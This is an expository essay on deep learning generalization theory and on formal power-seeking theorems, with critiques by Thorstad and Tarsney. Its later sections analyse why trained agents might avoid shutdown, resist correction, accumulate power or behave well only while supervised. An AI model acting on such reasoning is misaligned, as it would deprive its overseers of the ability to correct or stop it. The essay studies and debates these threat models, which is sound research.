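Suppose there are 10 patterns of strength 1 and 10,000 of strength 0.0001, and the model gets 100 examples. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.011, and the model learns 98.9% of each strong pattern but only 0.9% of each weak one. If the true function consists of strong patterns, the predicted error is about 0.013% of its variance. If it consists of weak ones, the error is about 110%, slightly worse than always predicting zero. As in the birthday example, a bound that ignored the true function would be the same in both cases.

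### A proposed mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this approach to deep learning as a whole. The expected theory, which the paper calls "learning mechanics", would describe how training proceeds and predict aggregate quantities such as the loss. It would put accurate average-case predictions ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds.

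They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Some simplified models have exact solutions. Kernel regression is one, and its predicted learning curves match the measured test performance of networks that stay nearly linear in their weights.
- Very wide or very deep networks often behave more simply than small ones.
- Some measurements follow simple laws. Test loss, for example, falls as a power of the computing power, the data and the size of the network.
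- Theorists can now separate the effects of some training settings, which lets engineers tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one.
- Different architectures often end up with similar internal representations.

A short calculation predicts how sharp the training loss can be before gradient descent becomes unstable, and this limit is easy to compare with measured sharpness. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. If the loss along that direction is $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $\theta$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta$, which is smaller in size only if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. For $\eta = 0.02$ the limit is 100. At a sharpness of 99, a hundred steps shrink $\theta$ to about 13% of its original size, but at 101 they make it about seven times as large.

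In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and co-authors trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent on the full training set. For each step size $\eta$, the sharpness rose to the predicted limit of $2/\eta$ and then hovered at or just above it. The weights didn't diverge because the real loss is not exactly quadratic, and growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

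Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that no theory reliably predicts the exponents of the power laws for test loss in advance, and that formulas based on nearly linear networks often overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

*Quick Paper Review*, the critical post that preceded *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, objects that most of this work explains facts people already knew. It reports that engineers have said academic theories of this kind haven't helped them with large language models, and it notes that the programme doesn't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues reply that theories of small parts can be useful long before there is a theory of a whole language model. The sharpness result supports them, but it doesn't predict what a network will do with a new input. That depends on which function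 training finds, and Simon and colleagues say it is an open question whether networks minimize some precise measure of complexity.

### How much of weight space each function occupies

A network with randomly drawn weights computes some function, and drawing the weights many times shows which functions are common. In 2019, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis did this for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If all were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never repeat a function. But some functions came up repeatedly, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity.

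Chris Mingard and co-authors later compared SGD with randomly sampling networks that fit the training data, and found that SGD tends to reach the same functions with similar probabilities. But their estimates relied on an approximation that assumes infinitely wide networks. In 2025 they reported that moving networks into a "chaotic" regime weakened the preference for simple functions and made generalization worse, which is better evidence that the preference matters.

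These results suggest the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well may occupy so much more space than the rest that almost any search will find one. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) proposed an early version, in which training reaches solutions that generalize well from a larger surrounding region than it does other solutions.

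### Poisoned minima

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), Huang, Emam and colleagues first checked that bad solutions exist. They trained a network both to label its training images correctly and to mislabel a second set of images from the same distribution. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, this "poisoned" network was 100% accurate on the training images but only 28.2% on test images. An ordinary network with the same architecture and starting weights was also 100% accurate on the training images, and 97.1% on test images.

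To compare volumes, they measured how far they could move from each solution, in 3,000 random directions, before the training loss exceeded 0.1. The regions around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. A small difference in width is enough to produce this, because volume grows as the radius raised to the number of weights. With 270,000 weights, a radius about 9% larger multiplies the volume by $10^{10{,}000}$.

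Architecture also affects how well a trained model generalizes. Huang and colleagues used SGD to train a linear model and a neural network on CIFAR-10, each with somewhat under 300,000 weights. Both fitted the training set perfectly, but the linear model scored 49% on test images and the network 92%.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) repeated the poisoning experiment on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to only about 3% of the original training set made the regions noticeably smaller. But a poisoned network also has more labels to fit than an ordinary one, so the comparison isn't quite even. A small volume also doesn't always mean a bad solution, since the same paper describes small, sharp minima that generalize well. These measurements each cover only the region around one solution, but the same function may also occur in many other parts of weight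 space.

### Random guessing against gradient descent

A more direct test is to train without gradients. Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew complete sets of weights at random until one fit every training example. On very small training sets, these networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD, which suggested that the optimizer contributed little.

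*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced the result to the starting weights. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks by SGD and 2,000 by random guessing, all of which fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang et al. had done, average accuracy on test images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With the usual, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing did no better than before.

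Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network gets every training label right, and SGD practically stops. Guessing is unaffected, because in these networks the scale of the weights doesn't change the classifications. Peleg and Hein conclude that solutions as good as those of well-tuned SGD occupy only a small part of the space of solutions that fit. Extra width improved SGD's results but not those of guessing, while extra depth hurt both. The effect of depth may not be general, because in matrix factorization, a common test case in theory, guessing provably gets worse with width but better with depth.

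Guessing is practical only for tiny training sets, since coin tosses match 32 yes-or-no labels about once in four billion tries. Studies with more data favoured the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) estimated the volumes of solutions for a small network that had to separate points on spirals, and found that the largest had very high test accuracy. Yang and co-authors reported similar results for many other tasks in 2026, although in one case large-volume solutions lost their advantage when the network was wide enough.

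Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. To do this, they ran a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination added a penalty that made later moves to it less likely, until the walk visited all combinations about equally often. They then used the accumulated penalties to estimate how common each combination was. Some runs took more than three weeks.

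The results below are for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random sampling" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit the training set perfectly. The last column is the error rate for random sampling divided by the error rate for gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
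| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Both methods do far better than the 10% expected from guessing labels, so the architecture contributes a lot. Pakman and colleagues emphasize that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks with more data, falling on MNIST from 30 percentage points to 13.5. But measured as a ratio of error rates, the advantage grows on MNIST and shrinks only on Fashion-MNIST. It is therefore uncertain whether the gap would close at realistic scales, and the networks people use have continuous weights and vastly more training data.

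### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains mathematically why some functions occupy more volume in the space of weights than others. For example, suppose a tiny network computes $a(bx_1 + cx_2)$ from two inputs, with the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In about 1.8% of draws, the pair of coefficients $(ab, ac)$ is within 0.01 of $(0, 0)$, which gives a function close to zero. About 0.008% of draws come equally close to the function $0.5x_1$. A tiny $a$ makes the output nearly zero whatever $b$ and $c$ are, while $0.5x_1$ requires $ab$ to be near 0.5 and $ac$ to be near 0. The first share is about 220 times the second, and about 2,200 times if the tolerance is 0.001 instead of 0.01.

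In general, the share of weight space whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, is 1/2 for the zero function in this example and 1 for $0.5x_1$. In a classical statistical model with $d$ parameters it is always $d/2$, but in a neural network it can be much smaller. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues on this basis that the number of weights overstates a network's complexity, so "overparametrized" networks are not really overparametrized.

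The theory applies to Bayesian learning, which starts with a distribution over weights and reweights each setting by how well it explains the data. After $n$ examples, a region of weight space with average loss $L$ and learning coefficient $\lambda$ has a probability roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. If two regions have the same loss but their learning coefficients differ by 5, then after 10,000 examples the simpler region, which has the lower coefficient, is about $10^{20}$ times more probable. The more complex region becomes more probable only if its loss is lower by more than $5\ln(10{,}000)/10{,}000$, or about 0.005 per example.

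Gradient descent does not draw samples from this distribution. Peleg and Hein's experiment shows that it can do better than random sampling, but it can do worse on parities, because a Bayesian sampler has to return the right rule once the examples rule out every other function the network can represent.

In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of singular learning theory accepts that the theory shows how very large models can generalize but does not fully explain why they do. The defender expects Bayesian probabilities to account for much of what SGD does, but says this work remains to be done. A critic there doubts that the terms containing $\lambda$ dominate at the sample sizes where networks begin to generalize, because the formula is most accurate for large $n$.

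### Choosing the distribution

An average over weights also needs a starting distribution, which somebody has to choose. Counting all functions equally leads back to the no-free-lunch theorem. Counting all weight settings equally favours simple functions, but this isn't a neutral choice either. If we remove the weight $a$ from the tiny network above, it can still represent exactly the same functions, but the zero function and $0.5x_1$ now get equal shares of about 0.008%. (Disputes about which goals training would give an AI system involve the same choice of what to count equally.)

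Pakman and colleagues add that volume alone can't explain generalization, because whether a solution generalizes depends on the true labels of inputs outside the training set. They treat the preference for simple functions as more basic, and argue that it makes the volume of good solutions large when the true rule is simple. Predicting generalization on a new task therefore requires evidence about the task as well as the network.

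## The power-seeking theorems and the case that they bear on trained agents

The power-seeking theorems also depend on a count, in this case of the goals an agent might have. They formalize an older argument that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to keep operating and gain resources.

### The informal thesis

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. A later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot plays no chess while it is off, so it should try to stay on.

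Bostrom (2012) named the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some things, such as survival, raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around, even if it places no value on its own survival.

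Bostrom described three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. If its designers are competent, one can look at the goal they meant to give it. If it is a copy of a human mind, it may have inherited human motives. Otherwise, one can look for means that would serve almost any goal, which requires little knowledge of the agent's own. The power-seeking theorems make this last approach precise, which requires a way to count the goals that a given means would serve.

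### What an agent can do, apart from what it wants

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The paper's processes have finitely many states and actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function gives every state a number, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy earns the largest expected total of discounted rewards.

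The theorems hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function, so Turner and colleagues first describe the agent's options without mentioning rewards. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$, its visit distribution lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state:

$$f^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\big(\text{probability of being in each state at time } t\big).$$

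An agent starts in state A with a discount rate of 0.9. If it stays in A forever, it makes $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ discounted visits to A. If it alternates between A and B, it makes about 5.26 to A and 4.74 to B. A policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. The set of available visit distributions therefore captures all the agent's options, whatever the rewards are.

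If an agent can stay in state A or move to state B and stay there, alternating between them is never strictly better than settling in whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call options like alternating dominated, and leave them out of several of their comparisons.

### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent would do on average over many reward functions. If $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most that an agent with reward function $R$ can earn from state $s$, then

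$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, which stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Their main example is a small environment in which an agent can enter a dead end, go left or go right. There are two further states on each side. On the left the agent can stay in only one of them, but on the right it can stay in either. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the dead end, the agent receives the same reward forever, so POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. In either of the two further states on the right, the agent can keep collecting the better of two rewards, so POWER is the average maximum of two draws, 2/3. In the state on the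 left where the agent can stay, POWER is about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because the agent can visit the neighbouring state only on every other step.

These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If only the dead end ever carries a reward, the dead end has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues also show that seeking POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In another environment, again with independent uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. So the claim that optimal policies tend to seek power isn't true by definition, and it needs conditions on the environment.

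### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Turner and colleagues permute the rewards to make a claim that doesn't depend on one distribution of rewards. The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function made by changing which states receive which rewards. For example, if four states have four different rewards, the orbit has $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ members.

An action is optimal "for most" reward functions, compared with another action, if in every orbit at least as many members favour it as favour the other. Members that favour neither action are not counted, and an even split is enough. Turner and colleagues apply the same definition to probability distributions over reward functions, whose orbits consist of permuted distributions. They compare the definition to a vote among the members of each orbit.

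The definition combines a worst case with an average. It covers every orbit, so starting from unusual rewards doesn't avoid the conclusion, but within an orbit it uses the counting measure. Spielman and Teng's smoothed analysis also combines the two, but its random changes are small, whereas a permutation can move the highest reward to any state.

### The theorems and the swap behind them

Proposition 6.9 of the paper compares two actions. Suppose the options available after the second action contain a copy of those available after the first, meaning that exchanging pairs of states can turn every option after the first into an option after the second. Under some further conditions, which keep the agent from reaching the same states by another route, the second action tends to be optimal and tends to lead to more POWER. The result holds at every discount rate. In the small environment above,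 going right tends to be optimal compared with going left.

Swapping rewards between the two sides shows why. Suppose some reward function makes the best plan on the left worth 7 and the best plan on the right worth 4. If we swap the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right, the right side now offers a plan worth 7, because it contains a copy of every plan on the left. Each plan on the left is now worth what its copy was worth before, which was at most 4, so going right is optimal. Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so no two reward functions turn into the same one. Every reward function that favours going left therefore has its own partner that favours going right, which means that at least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left.

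The necessary symmetry is hard to find at every discount rate. Theorem 6.13 requires less symmetry because it considers only agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited time. That average depends only on the long-run pattern an agent settles into, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle. If one set of these patterns contains a copy of another, and the remaining useful patterns share no states with either set, then optimal agents tend to settle in the larger set.

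Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent could also settle in another state, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than the first state. A robot can pass through a particular spot in a room and still end up elsewhere, but shutdown in these models is usually a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, so an agent that ends up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown completely. Touching a ghost in Pac-Man likewise leads to one "game over" state and rules out thousands of other end states that a surviving player could still reach. Most reward functions on these states favour avoiding the ghost, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

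### Twenty-four ways to assign the rewards

Suppose an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward has to choose between shutdown and a room with three states, any of which it can stay in. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 and the room has a POWER of 3/4, which is the average maximum of three draws.

If the four states have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, the agent will settle in the state with reward 4. Of the 24 possible assignments, 6 put the 4 on shutdown and 18 put it in the room, so the agent avoids shutdown in 75% of the orbit. The same is true of any four distinct rewards.

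If all 24 assignments were equally likely to come out of training, the agent would avoid shutdown with probability 0.75. But developers may reward an agent for accepting shutdown. If training puts 90% of the probability on the 6 assignments that favour shutdown, the agent avoids it with probability 0.1.

The theorem still holds when applied to the training process itself. Suppose the process spreads 90% of its probability evenly over those 6 assignments and 10% evenly over the other 18. Permuting the states gives four versions of the process, one for each state it could favour. In three of them the favoured state is in the room, and the agent avoids shutdown with probability 0.97. In the fourth, the favoured state is shutdown, and the probability is 0.1. Three of the four versions therefore usually produce an agent that avoids shutdown, as the theorem requires. The theorem gives all four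 versions equal weight, although the developers run only one of them.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their definition that "most" counts every member of an orbit equally, although some members may be more likely than others in practice. They add that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when their conditions hold. They note that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they expect that avoiding harmful incentives may still be hard.

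The paper's conclusion lists other gaps: most real tasks are only partly observable, and learned policies are rarely optimal. The paper doesn't claim to prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, but it conjectures that optimal agents with a discount rate near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Replacing optimality with retargetability

An agent can't use options it doesn't know about. An appendix to the paper describes an environment with five end states. Two are almost impossible to find because only one action in an astronomically large set leads to each. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has an effective POWER of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the end states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6. An agent's skill therefore affects how much power it has in practice and where it seeks more.

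*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It describes an agent by a function $p(X \mid \theta)$, the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set $X$ when its settings are $\theta$. The settings could be a utility function (a number for each outcome), a reward function used in training, or something else that one can permute.

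A decision procedure is retargetable from a set $A$ of outcomes to a set $B$ if permuting any settings that lead it to prefer $A$ can make it prefer $B$. It is $n$-fold retargetable if there are $n$ such permutations, all of them produce allowed settings, and no two ever produce the same settings. In that case, at least $n$ times as many members of every orbit lead to $B$ as to $A$.

In the shutdown example, three permutations do this. Each swaps the rewards of shutdown and one state in the room, and together they turn the 6 assignments that favour shutdown into 18 different ones that favour the room. This theorem therefore gives the full three-to-one majority, whereas Corollary 6.14 guarantees only that at least as many assignments favour the room as favour shutdown.

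Many other procedures give the same result. An agent that seeks the lowest reward ends up in shutdown under 6 of the 24 assignments. An agent that tosses a coin between the two highest rewards ends up there with an average probability of 25%. So does an agent that ignores rewards and picks its final state at random. But an agent that always chooses shutdown, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

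It also matters what one permutes. Turner and Tadepalli use the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player can take five actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose every action except climbing down leads to death. If one permutes rewards over the five actions, the highest reward falls on a fatal action in four cases out of five. If one permutes rewards over later outcomes, most permutations favour survival, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli think retargetability over actions is less concerning but also less useful in practice, since people want AI systems they can direct towards many different results.

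This argument is the theorems' main link to real training. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change to the rewards can make it produce an agent that leaves. Suppose a better algorithm can also explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If the agent it trains stays in the first room for the key, then the key must have a higher reward than the sword, and swapping the two rewards produces an agent that leaves. The rewards depend only on the items the player holds, so the argument doesn't need a separate reward for every possible screen.

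Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better training methods are usually more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. They wrote in 2022 that the agents of the time were safe in this respect because they couldn't learn such complicated sequences of actions. That reassurance weakens as agents become more capable. They say the link between training and power-seeking is partly speculative, because it assumes that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent. Even for a perfectly retargetable method, the majority is only across possible settings, so the 90% in the shutdown example is still possible. The paper lists an AI whose goals match human interests as a case in which the results aren't concerning.

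### Goals that training leaves open

Designers don't choose rewards at random, but they apply those rewards only in situations that occur in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what the theorem implies about other situations. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. If the agent has learned one of these goals, people can't tell which one by watching it in training.

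They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was compatible with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent that enters a new situation and can either shut down or continue. They make these assumptions:

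- The agent learned a goal in training, which one can represent as a reward function, though not necessarily the one its trainers used.
- That goal is a uniform random draw from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount rate is high, so the agent gives a lot of weight to the future.
- The new situation and the shutdown state did not occur in training, and the agent can't get from the new situation to any state that did.

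Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward of the shutdown state, which the agent here receives only once. Let $r_{\text{on}}$ be the reward of a state it can reach and keep revisiting, and let $V$ be the discounted number of visits it can make there. If shutting down is optimal, then $r_{\text{off}}$ is at least $V r_{\text{on}}$. If we exchange the two rewards, shutting down is worth $r_{\text{on}}$ and continuing is worth at least $V r_{\text{off}}$. Continuing is worth more whenever $V$ is greater than 1, so the agent then continues.

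The discount rate determines which states satisfy this condition. If the agent takes 100 steps to reach a state where it can stay, $V = \gamma^{99}/(1-\gamma)$. This is about 37 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, but about 0.0003 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

The exchange affects only states the agent never visited in training, so the new reward function is still compatible with the agent's training behaviour. If $n$ states satisfy the condition, there are $n$ such exchanges, and by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, the training-compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber the rest by at least $n$ to 1. With 99 such states, at least 99% of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

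This is an advance because it removes every goal that conflicts with the training data and still gives a large majority among those that remain. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that training and deployment have no states in common. If trainers had tested the agent's response to shutdown in similar states, an exchange could turn a compatible goal into an incompatible one, and the proof would fail.

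A different problem is that the uniform draw leaves out the inductive bias of training. It treats all rewards for unseen states alike, much as Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem treats all labels for unseen inputs alike. CoinRun shows that training can produce an unintended goal that nobody notices until the situation changes, which supports part of the argument. But it is also evidence against the uniform draw, because the agent had not learned arbitrary rewards for the new levels. It kept running to the end, a simple goal that it could carry over from training. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax and test.

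### Reasons to expect power-seeking from real systems

In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner went directly from the count to a forecast. He argued that most goals an agent could have conflict with human goals, so the agent "would very probably resist correction". The shutdown example shows that this step needs a further premise about what training selects. (Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimize reward, and the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support strong worries about catastrophe.)

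One possible premise is that training favours power-seeking goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with a misaligned goal of broad scope would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards, and training would reinforce that goal. If so, good behaviour in training would not reduce the share of power-seeking goals, because systems with such goals would also behave well. That would make the count more relevant, but only for systems that already have such goals and can tell when their supervisors might penalize them.

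Another approach is to find cases in which the count doesn't matter, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) does for agents that maximize expected utility. An agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Its power is the range of lotteries (assignments of probabilities to the outcomes) it can bring about. Tarsney treats a utility function as random if every permutation of it is equally likely, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and indifference between all outcomes has probability zero.

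If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger branch. Tarsney's Proposition 2 is stronger. If the larger branch's lotteries surround the smaller branch's, so that the agent could improve on any of the smaller branch's lotteries in every direction, the agent will choose the larger branch with probability 1.

Suppose that if an agent shuts down, outcomes X, Y and Z have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. If it stays on, it can shift up to 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that values the three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected value of 0.55 if it shuts down and 0.65 if it stays on. For an agent with the opposite values, the figures are 0.45 and 0.55. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes gains a tenth of the difference in value between its best and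 worst outcomes by staying on. The first agent would stay on even if that carried a 15% risk of ending up with Z whatever it did.

This argument uses no counting measure, so it would hold even if training put 90% of the probability on some subset of these goals. It differs from the 24 assignments because the agent can now get anything shutdown offers by staying on. Tarsney supposes, with some idealization, that a surviving agent can choose to do nothing and so produce the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. Survival then nearly always gives it more power in the strong sense. Money, energy and computing power may do so too, if they help with every goal.

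The argument is less secure if an agent cares about shutdown itself. An agent that wants to comply when people tell it to shut down doesn't get what it wants by staying on and doing nothing. Tarsney accepts that preferences about the agent's own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power, would rule out any conclusion that holds with probability 1, but replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. But developers can train for such an aversion, and how well they succeed is an empirical question.

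*The Veto Variable* (2026) says researchers have proved or measured power-seeking for optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, for learned goals under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, and for agents in small simulated worlds. It leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

Tarsney argues that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to justify concern, and that developers may find it hard to be very confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency out. However, the counting theorems don't put a lower limit on that chance, because training could concentrate on any part of an orbit. Tarsney says the paper gives no reason to think that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random.

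Even for random goals, many situations have no clear ranking by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, an agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes is certain to get a good result in the first situation and has a 92% chance in the second. An agent that wants only one of the ten has an 11% chance of getting it in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose, because their choices depend on what kinds of goals are common.

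The difficulty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That would be nearly the best possible position for almost any goal, so an agent might accept great sacrifices or risks to reach it. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most useful for predicting what AI agents will do when they have such an opportunity. It may be of rather little use in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other things.

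## Objections to reading the power-seeking theorems as predictions

Critics of the power-seeking theorems mostly accept the proofs but dispute their implications for the AI systems that people will build. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the fullest criticism, mainly of the theorems of Turner and colleagues.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

People use the theorems to support the argument that AI agents will seek power until they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says this argument needs a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain aims so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent might not go that far even if power would help it reach its goals. Money would help most people reach theirs, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with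 it, because they also care about fairness and other people.

The theorems conclude instead that most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad points out that resistance to shutdown matters mainly at a later step of the argument, as a reply to people who think we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over. It gives no reason to expect an AI to make that attempt.

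The theorems define POWER as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so this notion doesn't close the gap. An agent could seek POWER to save the whales. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings the others suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the order without having taken any from the rest. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

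Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who cites the theorems as proof that AI would take over. It is weaker against the narrower worry that an agent would resist shutdown, which is a serious problem for its developers whatever the agent does next.

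### Dreamland

Suppose again that a patient agent chooses between shutdown and a room with three states, so that 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards favour the room. Now replace the shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland has 12 states, there are 15 places where the agent could settle, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 80% of the possible assignments. With 27 states, the figure is 90%. The majority now favors Dreamland, although an agent that counts sheep forever is as harmless to everyone outside as one that is off. The same reversal happens in the small environment Turner and colleagues use as their main example. Once Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of the options in either room,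 their theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal at every discount rate.

Thorstad considers two replies. Defenders of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would easily fix the danger. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states are and value them all about equally. In that case the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do, and it shouldn't matter that shutdown is a single state either.

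A critic made a related point in an online discussion of the theorems. Adding a log of past actions to the description of every state doesn't change how the environment works, but it makes it possible to give every state the same number of distinguishable futures. If rewards are random and independent, all states then have equal POWER.

Some versions of the argument resist this objection. In Turner and Tadepalli's *Montezuma's Revenge* example, rewards depend only on the items a player holds. If rewards depend on such features and all Dreamland states share them, the extra states add nothing to the count. But somebody has to choose the features, and that choice affects the size of the majority. Tarsney's strongest result compares the sets of lotteries that an agent can bring about, without counting anything. If the agent cares only about the outside world, everything it could do in Dreamland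 leads to the same lottery. Dreamland is therefore a good objection to counting states, but staying on may still help an agent whose goals concern the outside world.

### Permuted values and actual agents

Thorstad also argues that we can infer little about how any given agent will behave from facts about permutations. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each of two states on the left at 2 and each of two states on the right at 1. It will shut down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s gives values that favour going right, but the agent acts on the values it has. The swap is informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with the other values.

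A person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her might value these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500, respectively. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the outcomes, 18 favour a crime, the same majority as in the shutdown example. Adding more possible crimes increases the majority without making the person any more dangerous. Thorstad expects a capable AI to be like this person if its training data are reasonably good, even if far from perfect.

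The example shows that most permutations can favour a behaviour that has a negligible chance of occurring. Whether trained AI systems resemble this person is an empirical question, and Thorstad offers little evidence on it. For example, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cancer cure sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognize the moral objection, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a model would do with real tools and a difficult task.

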